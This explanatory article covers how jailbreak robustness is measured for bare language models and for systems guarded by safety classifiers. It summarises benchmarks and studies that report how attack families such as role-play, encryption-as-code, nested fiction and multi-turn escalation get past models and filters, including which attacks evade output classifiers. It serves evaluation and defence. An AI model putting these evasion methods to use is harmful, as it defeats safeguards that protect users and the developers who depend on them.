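# Jailbreak robustness of the bare model and of the deployed system with safety classifiers

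## What is tested: the model alone or the whole system

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to help anyway. Testers measure robustness by sending many harmful requests as jailbreaks and counting how many get a harmful answer.

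A jailbreak success rate can describe either the bare model or the deployed system. The bare model is the language model with its own refusal training and no separate classifier. The deployed system is the model together with every safeguard users encounter, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account rules. The two rates can differ enough to reverse the ranking of two products.

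*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defences, distinguishes "model-level" defences, which change the model itself, from "system-level" defences, which add safety measures on top of it. Its experiments covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, and concentrated on model-level defences. No model resisted every attack, and no attack broke every model.

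OpenAI still publishes jailbreak results for the bare model. In the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship, attackers faced the main model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that the results cover only one layer of its defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, at that layer, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Sol had classifiers around it in production, the 59% figure does not mean that 41% of such attacks worked on Sol as customers used it.

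### Refusal training and classifiers

Before release, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for recognising and declining harmful requests. This refusal training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the same network writes both the answers and the refusals. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the refusal training, but none of the classifiers the developer may run on its own servers.

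A classifier is a separate program that takes in text and returns a label or a score. Many classifiers are guard models, which are language models that a developer has trained or prompted to label text as harmful or harmless. Others work on the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A developer can retrain a classifier, or change the score at which it reacts, without changing the model. However, a classifier will also flag some harmless requests that the model would have answered well.

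### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user sends a harmful request in an encoding that hides its wording. An input classifier judges the prompt before or while the model answers, and it may check more than the user's last message. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks also cover memory, files, web search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

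If the prompt passes the input classifier, the model either refuses or complies. If it complies, an output classifier judges the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. An exchange classifier judges the prompt and answer together, which helps when the answer looks harmless on its own. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes such a pipeline as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt, and counts an attack as successful only if it passes both filters and produces harmful output. Slower checks come afterwards, such as the automated systems mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which look across several conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal.

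The encoded request could get through all of this. The input classifier may fail to recognize it as harmful, and the model may decode it and reply in the same encoding, which the output classifier may also fail to recognize. Mazeika and colleagues pointed to this weakness of output filters, citing earlier work. A role-play attack, by contrast, may get past the model, but the harmful answer is then usually in plain words, which output classifiers handle best. The model and the classifiers thus have different weaknesses, which cause most of the difficulty in comparing test results.

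### What happens when a classifier fires

A classifier fires when its score crosses the threshold the developer set. The product's design determines what the user then sees.

The system may block the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a request to Claude's programming interface (API) is blocked before any output, the API returns an ordinary successful response with no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and, usually, the policy area concerned. A test script that checks only for error codes will miss the block. On Opus 5 and 5.5, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning always end in such a block.

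The system may also stop the model partway through an answer. The Claude API can do this, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. An attacker has no reason to discard it, so a tester must decide whether a partial answer counts as harmful. OpenAI's activation classifiers can interrupt GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra during generation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* also describes an error that customers with a zero-data-retention agreement can receive in the middle of a streamed response. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may instead hold back the stream for a suspicious user while a further check runs, and if the check fails, no text appears.

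Handing the request to a weaker model is the option that causes testers the most trouble. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Opus 5.5 hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. This fallback is on by default in Anthropic's own apps, but API customers have to configure it, so one model name refers to two deployed systems. Once a conversation on the API has fallen back, later requests that allow fallbacks go straight to the substitute for about an hour, when the routing works. Someone who runs a long multi-turn jailbreak against Fable 5 may therefore spend most of it attacking Opus 4.8. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records which model served each response, but UK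 AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the mechanism works only on Anthropic's own API. On the other clouds it names, Inspect ignores the setting and issues a warning.

Finally, the developer may act on the account. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if it continues past a set period, usually seven days. OpenAI can also block a single end user, using an identifier that the customer's application sends. It makes Astra itself refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. A tester who sends thousands of harmful prompts from one account may therefore change the system partway through the test.

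### What the measures mean

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model or system being tested returns a harmful answer to the user. The answers are usually graded by a classifier that is part of the test, not one of the safeguards. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model as their grader. To measure a model's safety separately from its ability, they counted a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success for most requests, even if, for example, the resulting code did not work. This choice is sensible, but it counts a jailbreak as fully successful even when it makes the model much less capable. The loss of task accuracy that a jailbreak causes is called the jailbreak tax, and it needs to be measured separately. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, with the string-matching graders of earlier papers, changing only how much text the model generated could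 shift the success rate by up to 30%.

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that work by the same mechanism, such as role-play, encoding or gradual escalation over several turns. There is no agreed list of families. Xin and colleagues use five categories, including one for attacks that an algorithm optimises and one for attacks that a second language model writes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from combinations of 67 components, so one attack can use both role-play and encoding. Researchers who report results by family have to decide how to classify such attacks.

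Testers write a fixed attack in advance, whereas they revise an adaptive attack based on how the system under test responds. Timm and colleagues call these static and dynamic attacks. They count an attack as dynamic only if it involves iterative search against the target, so a prepared follow-up message that is sent regardless of the model's answer is still static.

Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, but their origin can bias a comparison. The fixed set in the Astra system card came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol because the prompts were designed to break earlier models. Part of Astra's lead on that set may therefore reflect how OpenAI assembled it. Astra also improved against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, which is better evidence of robustness.

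For those adaptive tests, OpenAI reports results by attacker budget. If the attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it stays safe in all n. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of working, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Account rules matter because they limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Each study sets its own threshold. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in at least one of the domains they tested, so their count of universal jailbreaks can't be compared with counts that use a different threshold.

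The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a classifier flags. It belongs beside every detection figure, because a classifier that flagged every request would catch every attack but be useless. Developers accept some false positives on purpose. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, call the safeguards on Fable 5 deliberately conservative. Anthropic's billing rules give a rough hint of where false positives are most common. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for early refusals in biology, frontier-model development and reasoning extraction, where it measures few false positives, but not for those in cybersecurity.

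### From two failure rates to one

Testers who know how often the bare model fails, and how often the classifiers fail, can combine the two. They have to do it family by family:

system success = sum over attack families of (weight of the family) × (share of attempts on which the model complies) × (share of those successes that the classifiers miss)

The weights are the families' shares of all attempts and add up to one. The last factor is the evasion rate, the share of jailbroken exchanges that a classifier does not flag. If the system hands flagged requests to a substitute model, the total must also include the share of attempts that end in a harmful answer from the substitute.

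The miss rate has to be calculated from successful attacks. Suppose testers send 100 encoded requests and the model complies with 20. An output classifier flags 15 of the 20 harmful answers and, correctly, none of the 80 refusals. It has missed 5 of 20 successes, or 25%. Dividing all unflagged attempts by all attempts would give 85%. The same error can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose an input classifier flags 76 of the 80 prompts that the model would have refused anyway, but only 4 of the 20 that work. It has caught 80% of all attempts but missed 16 of the 20 successful ones, which is a miss rate of 80%. Xin and colleagues report a "pass rate" with all harmful prompts in the denominator, so their figure cannot serve as the last factor in the formula.

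To measure what share of the jailbreaks that succeed against the model are caught by the classifiers, testers have to run the model with the classifiers off or set to log without blocking, keep the attempts that produced a harmful answer, and check which of those the classifiers flag. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial product because they see only the final output.

Another invented example shows how far the bare-model ranking can mislead. Two models with the same safety classifiers face equal numbers of role-play and encoded attacks.

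| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Missed by the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies, role-play | 20% | 70% | 5% of successes |
| Model complies, encoded | 40% | 10% | 80% of successes |
| Mean success, bare model | 30% | 40% | |
| Success against the whole system | 16.5% | 5.75% | |

The attack success rate against the whole system is 16.5% with A (half of 20% × 5% plus half of 40% × 80%) and 5.75% with B (half of 70% × 5% plus half of 10% × 80%). A is the more robust bare model but makes the weaker system, because it fails mostly on attacks that the classifiers usually miss. B's large weakness to role-play adds only 1.75 percentage points, because the classifiers catch nearly all of those attacks.

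Using averages gives the wrong ranking. The classifiers' mean miss rate over the two families is 42.5%, and multiplying the bare-model means by it gives 12.75% for A and 17% for B, which makes A look more robust. A tester also can't apply the miss rate measured on one model to another, because the classifiers miss 55% of the successful attacks on A and about 14% of those on B.

The result also depends on how the attack families are weighted, and nobody knows the true mix of attacks that a product will face. With these figures, A is the safer bare model when role-play makes up more than 37.5% of attempts, but the safer system only when it makes up more than about 91%. An adaptive attacker would use only the family that works best. Against both systems that is encoding, which succeeds 32% of the time on A and 8% on B.

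Multiplying the miss rates of a system's classifiers gives the combined miss rate only if the classifiers fail independently. If an input classifier misses 20% of successful attacks and an output classifier misses 10%, the product is 2%. But if every attack that gets past the output classifier also gets past the input classifier, the true figure is 10%. Encoded attacks are one reason to expect such overlap, because the same encoding can hide harmful content from both classifiers.

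Independence within each attack family would not justify multiplying the classifiers' overall miss rates either. Suppose two classifiers guard Model A, each with the miss rates in the table, and their errors are independent among role-play attacks and among encoded attacks. Each misses 55% of all successful attacks, and the product of the two rates is about 30%. The pair actually misses about 43%, because most of A's failures are encoded attacks and the pair misses 64% of those. Logging every classifier's verdict on the same successful attacks and counting the attacks that none of them flagged avoids this problem.

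## Eight open-weight models in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, released a jailbreak benchmark that comes close to testing the bare model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) compares how eight open-weight models answered the same harmful requests in plain words and rewritten as jailbreaks.

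The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark chose its models by popularity. It ranked the chat models offered by Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, by one month of downloads from the model repository Hugging Face, and allowed each vendor one model per size class. It selected ten, but two dropped out when Together AI changed its catalogue. Three of the remaining eight are "accessible" models, with 31 billion parameters (31B) or fewer: Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. Closed commercial models were left for a later version, partly because their providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing.

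### Whether a filter stood in front of the models

Maple and colleagues do not state whether a safety filter was on, but it probably was not. Together AI's *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) describes the safety model as optional, and customers turn it on by adding a parameter to their request. Maple and colleagues also expect systems with guardrails to do better than bare models, and they describe results for such systems as still to come. Their figures are therefore best read as figures for bare models, although strictly they describe each model as Together AI served it. The Qwen model, for instance, ran with its weights stored at reduced precision.

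MLCommons does separate bare models from deployed systems in AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, which uses plain prompts and no jailbreaks. One edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* has a list of "Bare Models", with no external filtering, and a list of "AI Systems", which may include guardrails. Some models appear in both. Another edition puts everything in one list, which makes the effect of a filter easy to see. Mistral Large 24.11 and the smaller Ministral 8B each get a grade of Fair (more than 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as a reference model) on their own and Good (between half and 1.5 times as many) with output moderation.

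The jailbreak benchmark sorts its eight models by size but does not label them as bare models or moderated systems. Readers have to infer that its grades belong with the bare-model results, and that a moderated product built on the same weights could get a different grade.

### The requests, the attacks and the judges

The test starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and hate. To choose them, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts through 12 models and kept those that at least two models answered unsafely. They ranked the remaining prompts within each hazard by how many models answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 of the top 75 for each hazard, preferring short, direct requests that were easy to rewrite.

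This selection keeps requests that most models refuse but some don't. It also excludes every request that all 12 models handled safely, where an attack has the most room to increase unsafe responses. The unsafe rate on the plain prompts is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models fail on harmful requests in general.

The researchers rewrote the requests using twelve published single-turn attacks, with at least one from each of eight categories that MLCommons defines by mechanism. They excluded the only attack in the "content framing and deception" category from the results because of a limitation in the automated judges, which left eleven fixed attacks in seven categories. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train against them.

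Maple and colleagues tuned each attack by trying several on three models and keeping the configurations that worked best. They intended these models to be separate from the eight under test, but found after the run that one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, was in both groups. It had also been used to help generate the prompts for one attack. They warn that its result may look worse than it should. Two of the three tuning models were small (7B and 9B), which may have favoured attacks that work on small models.

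An ensemble of language models judged the answers on two scales from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives the user practical help. A 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, except for privacy and sexual content, where only enablement counts. An answer that complies with a harmful request as if it were routine gets a 2 for legitimization, so it can count as unsafe even if its help is useless, as in *HarmBench*.

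### What the attacks changed

Maple and colleagues summarise each comparison as a resilience gap, which is the drop in the share of safe answers from the plain prompts to the attacked prompts. Across all models and hazards, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, attacked prompts | Gap (points) |
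|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The share of unsafe answers varies widely across the eleven hazards on plain prompts but much less under attack, where it ranges from 14.78% to 22.66%. The models refuse plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, so attacks had more room to increase unsafe answers on those topics. The plain-prompt rates come from only 192 answers per hazard (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers.

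The gap also differed by model size. It averaged about 21 points for the three accessible models and roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave a smaller share of unsafe answers under attack than to the plain prompts. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

The difference between the size classes is necessarily preliminary, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, because one class has only three models. It also depends on the size cut-off. They put Gemma 4 31B in the larger class, although its name suggests a size right at the cut-off. Counting it as accessible would have lowered the accessible class's mean gap from about 21 points to below 16.

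The rate of unsafe answers varied about as much between attacks as between models. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, and wrappers and schemas, which ask for the answer in a structured format, drew them 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct commands to override the rules and the two categories of small changes to the text drew them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. The same models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests, so these weaker attacks raised the rate by at most about four percentage points. Maple and colleagues suggest that an attack works better when it puts the request in a seemingly legitimate context than when it only changes how the request looks.

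### Why some models looked safer under attack

Negative gaps are odd, because rewriting a harmful request as a jailbreak should not make a model safer. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that in the previous version of the benchmark, none of 39 systems scored better under attack than on plain prompts. That version used different models, prompts, attacks and judges, so the difference doesn't show that models have improved.

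Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and say that their results can't distinguish between them. The model may answer harmlessly only because it can't decode or follow the rewritten prompt. The judges may fail to recognise a harmful answer in an unusual format. The model may actually be robust, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request it contains.

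A model that refuses because it recognises the form of an attack would score well here, but it would also refuse a harmless question in the same form. Maple and colleagues therefore want safety scores read next to capability scores, since a system that does nothing is perfectly safe, and they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. One way would be to apply the same eleven attacks to harmless requests and count the refusals. Recognising the form also gives no protection when the form changes. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites harmful AILuminate tasks in literary and scholarly styles to see whether models still refuse when harmful prompts take unfamiliar forms.

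*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI study, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request made without a jailbreak, but three attacks each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The attack that always succeeded was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor. It worked without changes and needed no access beyond the user's prompt.

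The requests, host and judging differ from MLCommons's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. Still, this was a fixed attack already in circulation, the kind the MLCommons benchmark is meant to cover. The negative gap means that DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted eleven particular attacks as MLCommons configured them.

### What the judges got wrong

Maple and colleagues collected 859 human-labelled answers to choose and check the automated judges. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 and agreed well on whether an answer was unsafe (0.88), but less well on legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). A single reviewer labelled each of the rest. Measured against these labels, the judges passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe. Maple and colleagues had tuned them to miss few unsafe answers, accepting more false alarms.

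The judges can't have wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in the main run, because the unsafe rate would then have been at least 37.9%, and the reported rates are 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers came from 15 requests under ten attacks and were probably much harder to judge than those in the main run. The judges' error rate on the answers behind the published results is therefore unknown, so the published rates can't be corrected.

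The gap between the unsafe rates on plain and attacked prompts is no more reliable than the rates themselves, because it depends on whether the judges err equally often on both kinds of answer. Suppose the judges miss 16.4% of unsafe answers on all prompts and also wrongly flag 10% of safe answers (the 10% is invented for illustration). If they wrongly flag 10% on both plain and attacked prompts, the true gap is about 10 points, larger than the reported one. If they do so only on attacked prompts, the true unsafe rate is about 13% before the attacks and 12% after them, so the average gap disappears. Maple and colleagues found that answers to attacked prompts are harder to judge, so the error rates may well differ. They argue that the judges are stable enough for grading models against each other, but concede that the errors may vary by model, attack and hazard.

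### The gap and the attacked rate can disagree

Even with perfect judges, the resilience gap would not show which model is safer to use. Take two invented models:

| Invented figures | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, attacked prompts | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 12% | 10 |
| Model D | 20% | 25% | 5 |

D gives unsafe answers about twice as often as C under attack and ten times as often without one, but it looks more resilient because its gap is smaller. The gap is smaller because D already refused less often without an attack, which left fewer refusals for an attack to remove. A model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero, as does a model that refuses everything.

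MLCommons grades each model by comparing its unsafe rate under attack with that of a reference model, and also reports the gap between the model's unsafe rates with and without attacks. For anyone choosing a model, the rate under attack is a better basis for grades than the gap. The gap helps developers see how much of a model's unsafe behaviour the attacks caused.

### Adding classifiers to one of these models

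If a company builds a product on Kimi K2.6 and adds input and output classifiers that only block, leaving the model unchanged, the product should do no worse on the MLCommons prompts than the bare model did. The bare model's rate of harmful answers is therefore a rough upper limit on the product's rate for these attacks, subject to the judges' errors. The benchmark also gives some idea of which attacks the classifiers will need to catch, mainly role-play, templates and structured wrappers. Encoded text is hard for many classifiers, but these models seldom gave harmful answers to it. If that is because they couldn't decode the prompts, a more capable model may decode them and give harmful answers more often.

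To estimate how far below the ceiling the product will fall, the company would need Kimi K2.6's failure rate for each attack category, but Maple and colleagues publish those rates only as averages over all eight models. They withhold the figures for individual models because they cannot yet calculate proper margins of error for them. Even those figures would not measure the effect of classifiers that MLCommons did not run.

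The test also does not cover adaptive attacks or multi-turn conversations. Cisco (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attack success on commercial models and found differences of up to 55 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and about 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A good single-turn result is therefore weak evidence about longer conversations, with or without a filter.

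Maple and colleagues expect systems with guardrails to perform better when the model inside them is more resilient. With a fixed set of classifiers, that seems likely if the more resilient model does better in every attack category. But it may not hold if the model is only better on average, as in the earlier example of Models A and B, and the published grades and gaps are averages.

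## Ten jailbreak methods against off-the-shelf safety filters

MLCommons tested popular models without classifiers. Xin and colleagues tested older models but added classifiers. They ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven language models and checked the prompts and answers with six safety filters that any developer can obtain. For each attack, their December 2025 paper gives the success rate against the bare model and the share of attempts that each filter let through.

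### The prompts, models and filters

Xin and colleagues merged five public collections of test prompts, removed duplicate requests and kept 417 harmful prompts in ten categories. They paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic, such as a request for bomb-making instructions with one about how bomb technology has developed. The harmless prompts share much of their vocabulary with the harmful ones, so they are a hard test for false alarms.

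Five of the models are open-weight, with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama 3.1, Mistral-7B, Vicuna and Qwen 2.5. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All seven came out before 2025, so the attack success rates against them are a poor guide to current models. The results on how each kind of attack affects the filters will probably stay useful for longer.

OpenAI's moderation API and Meta's LlamaGuard are guard models that classify text by type of harm, such as violence or hate speech. Xin and colleagues also asked o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, whether a text described harmful behaviour. PromptGuard, also from Meta, and InjecGuard are small classifiers that detect the form of an attack rather than harmful content. They cover jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read).

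GradSafe pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how training on that pair would change the weights of a language model, here Llama-2. Openly harmful requests produce similar changes, and GradSafe flags a prompt if the changes it produces are close enough to theirs. Unlike the other five filters, GradSafe can check only prompts, not answers.

For each attack, the bare success rate is the share of the 417 attempts that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, with no filter present. The pass rate is the share of all 417 attempts in which a given filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. A low pass rate is good for the defender.

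### How each attack fared

The ten attacks fall into five families. AutoDAN and an attack Xin and colleagues call "Adaptive" use automated search to find wording that makes the model more likely to comply. PAIR, TAP and AdvPrompter use a second language model to write the jailbreak. DrAttack, DeepInception and ReNeLLM disguise the request by splitting it up, placing it in a fictional story or embedding it in an ordinary task. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a programming exercise. Crescendo builds up to the request over several turns.

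The table lists six attacks on Mistral-7B, three on Vicuna-7B and Crescendo on GPT-4 Turbo. Crescendo appears only in the results for the two commercial models.

| Attack | Model | Bare success | Pass rate, OpenAI | Pass rate, LlamaGuard | Pass rate, GradSafe | Pass rate, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 98% | 37% | 13% | 24% | 5% |
| Adaptive | Mistral | 99% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
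| PAIR | Mistral | 94% | 18% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| TAP | Mistral | 98% | 28% | 8% | 11% | 1% |
| DrAttack | Mistral | 67% | 29% | 26% | 91% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | Mistral | 42% | 64% | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | Vicuna | 49% | 21% | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna | 62% | 26% | 9% | 82% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | Vicuna | 85% | 35% | 5% | 99% | 0% |
| Crescendo | GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 22% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

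The most successful attack on bare Mistral, Adaptive, is among the easiest to filter. It succeeds 99% of the time with no filter, but none of its attempts get past OpenAI's filter. CodeChameleon is the least successful of the six attacks, at 42%, but 64% of its attempts get past OpenAI's filter, 20% get past LlamaGuard and all of them get past GradSafe. A developer who ranked the attacks by their success against the bare model would therefore put the most effort into Adaptive, which OpenAI's free filter already stops.

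The "Adaptive" attack adapts to the language model, using the model's own word probabilities to guide its search, but it takes no account of a filter. Xin and colleagues ran all the attacks in their official versions and say a limited budget for commercial models kept them from trying more. In the terms used earlier, every attack here is fixed with respect to the filters. The 0% shows that OpenAI's filter recognises the Adaptive attack, and an attacker who knew about the filter would choose or build a different attack.

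GradSafe catches most prompts written by a search algorithm or a second model, but misses at least 82% of those from the four attacks that disguise or encrypt the request. Xin and colleagues attribute this difference to its reliance on a meaningful request paired with "Sure". When the harmful request is in pieces or in code, the pair no longer resembles the openly harmful examples, so GradSafe has little signal to detect.

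Small differences in the table don't mean much because some of the reported rates are inconsistent. GradSafe makes one check per prompt, so its detection rate and pass rate should add up to 100%, but on Mistral they add up to 97% for AutoDAN and "Adaptive". On Llama 3.1, its detection rate for DeepInception is listed as 15% and its pass rate as 100%. The large gaps between families are much bigger than most of these errors.

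### What input and output screening catch

The pass rate combines two checks, one on the prompt (input) and one on the answer (output). Their separate detection rates show that they catch different attacks. Each rate below is the share of all attempts that the given check flagged.

| Attack | Model | OpenAI, input | OpenAI, output | LlamaGuard, input | LlamaGuard, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
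| Adaptive | Mistral | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| PAIR | Mistral | 73% | 78% | 87% | 76% |
| DrAttack | Mistral | 70% | 35% | 58% | 31% |
| CodeChameleon | Mistral | 3% | 36% | 43% | 74% |
| ReNeLLM | Vicuna | 41% | 58% | 86% | 95% |
| Crescendo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 17% | 96% | 14% |

Search-based attacks make the model more willing to answer but do not hide what the attacker wants, so a filter has plenty to detect in both the prompt and the openly harmful answer. PAIR and TAP put the request in a story or a professional role, which lowers input detection somewhat, but the answers remain easy to recognise, at least for some filters. For example, o3 flagged 98% of the answers that PAIR obtained from Mistral.

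CodeChameleon shows the clearest difference between the input and output checks. OpenAI's filter flagged 3% of the prompts and 36% of the answers. It flagged few prompts because an encrypted request contains almost none of the language the filter detects. Mistral had to decode the request before acting on it, and it often answered in plain text. An output classifier is therefore the more useful check against this attack, provided the attacker does not also get the model to encode its answer.

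LlamaGuard flagged 74% of the answers to CodeChameleon prompts, while GPT-4 judged 42% to be successful jailbreaks. At least 32% of all answers must therefore have been flagged but not judged successful. Some of these may repeat the decoded request or comply only in part. On the judge's scale of 1 to 10, only answers that fully carry out the harmful task score 10, so a partly harmful answer can count as a failed attack and still deserve a flag.

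DrAttack shows the opposite mismatch. It succeeded 67% of the time, but OpenAI's filter flagged only 35% of the answers and LlamaGuard 31%, so each filter missed at least about half of the successful answers. The answers may be too vague to trigger a filter, or GPT-4 may have labeled some text harmful that the filters' policies allow.

Filters flagged inputs from Crescendo, the only multi-turn attack in the study, at almost the same rates as plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. OpenAI's filter flagged 77% of the plain requests and 76% of the Crescendo inputs, LlamaGuard 96% of both, GradSafe 97% of both, and InjecGuard 47% and 45%. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters detect Crescendo well despite its gradual escalation, but the simplest explanation is that the text the filters checked stated the goal about as openly as the original request did. If so, the result is weak evidence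 that a filter can recognise a harmful conversation while the individual messages still look innocent. The answers were much harder to detect. Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo in 32% of attempts, and LlamaGuard flagged only 14% of the answers.

### Detection rates and false alarms

PromptGuard has a pass rate of 2% or less for all six attacks on Mistral in the table above, which looks like the best result of any guard model in the study. It also flagged every one of the 417 harmless prompts. These are the rates for the plain prompts, with no jailbreak applied:

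| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard's flag is uninformative here because the filter reacts the same way whatever the prompt contains. One reason may be that Xin and colleagues added together its separate scores for jailbreaks and injections. An injection is an instruction where none should be, such as in a web page the model is reading. A user's ordinary request is also an instruction, so a high injection score for it would not be surprising.

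This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak. PromptGuard satisfies that condition for any attack, including one that no useful filter could detect. The conclusion has to rest on o3 and LlamaGuard. For o3 the support is strong, since its pass rates in the first table never exceed 5%, but it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts and took far longer than LlamaGuard. The paper's cost table gives 7.22 seconds per exchange for o3 and 0.028 for LlamaGuard. (The accompanying text gives the same numbers in milliseconds, which is implausible for a reasoning model.)

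A false-positive rate matters more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. With the rates above, LlamaGuard would catch 96 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 6,000 of the others, so more than 98% of its flags would be false alarms. The false-positive rate on real traffic would be lower, because few users ask about sensitive topics such as the history of bombs. The matched prompts show how well a filter separates harmful from harmless requests on those topics, but they overstate how often it would wrongly flag ordinary requests.

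### What the pass rate counts

The pass rate also counts attempts that the model refused, so it does not measure how often the model complied and the filter missed it on the same attempt. For example, DeepInception had a 27% pass rate on Qwen 2.5 under OpenAI's filter but never drew a harmful answer from the model, so the system failed in none of those cases. This is also why CodeChameleon's pass rate on Mistral can be higher than its success rate.

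The problem can make a model look worse because it refuses. AutoDAN succeeds against bare Llama-2 only 17% of the time, compared with 98% for bare Mistral. Yet under OpenAI's filter, its pass rate is higher on Llama-2 (57%) than on Mistral (37%). Most of the attempts that passed on Llama-2 ended in a harmless answer, so the filter had nothing to flag in the output.

Although Xin and colleagues do not report the joint rate for Llama-2, their two published rates limit what it can be. Let s be the bare success rate, p the pass rate, and j the share of attempts that are both harmful and unblocked. Every attempt that counts towards j also counts towards s and towards p, so j can't be larger than the smaller of the two. For the lower limit, consider the attempts that do not count towards j. Each of them either failed against the model, which happened in a share 1 − s of attempts, or drew a flag,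 which happened in a share 1 − p. Together these cannot exceed (1 − s) + (1 − p), so at least s + p − 1 of all attempts must be left. This gives

max(0, s + p − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(s, p)

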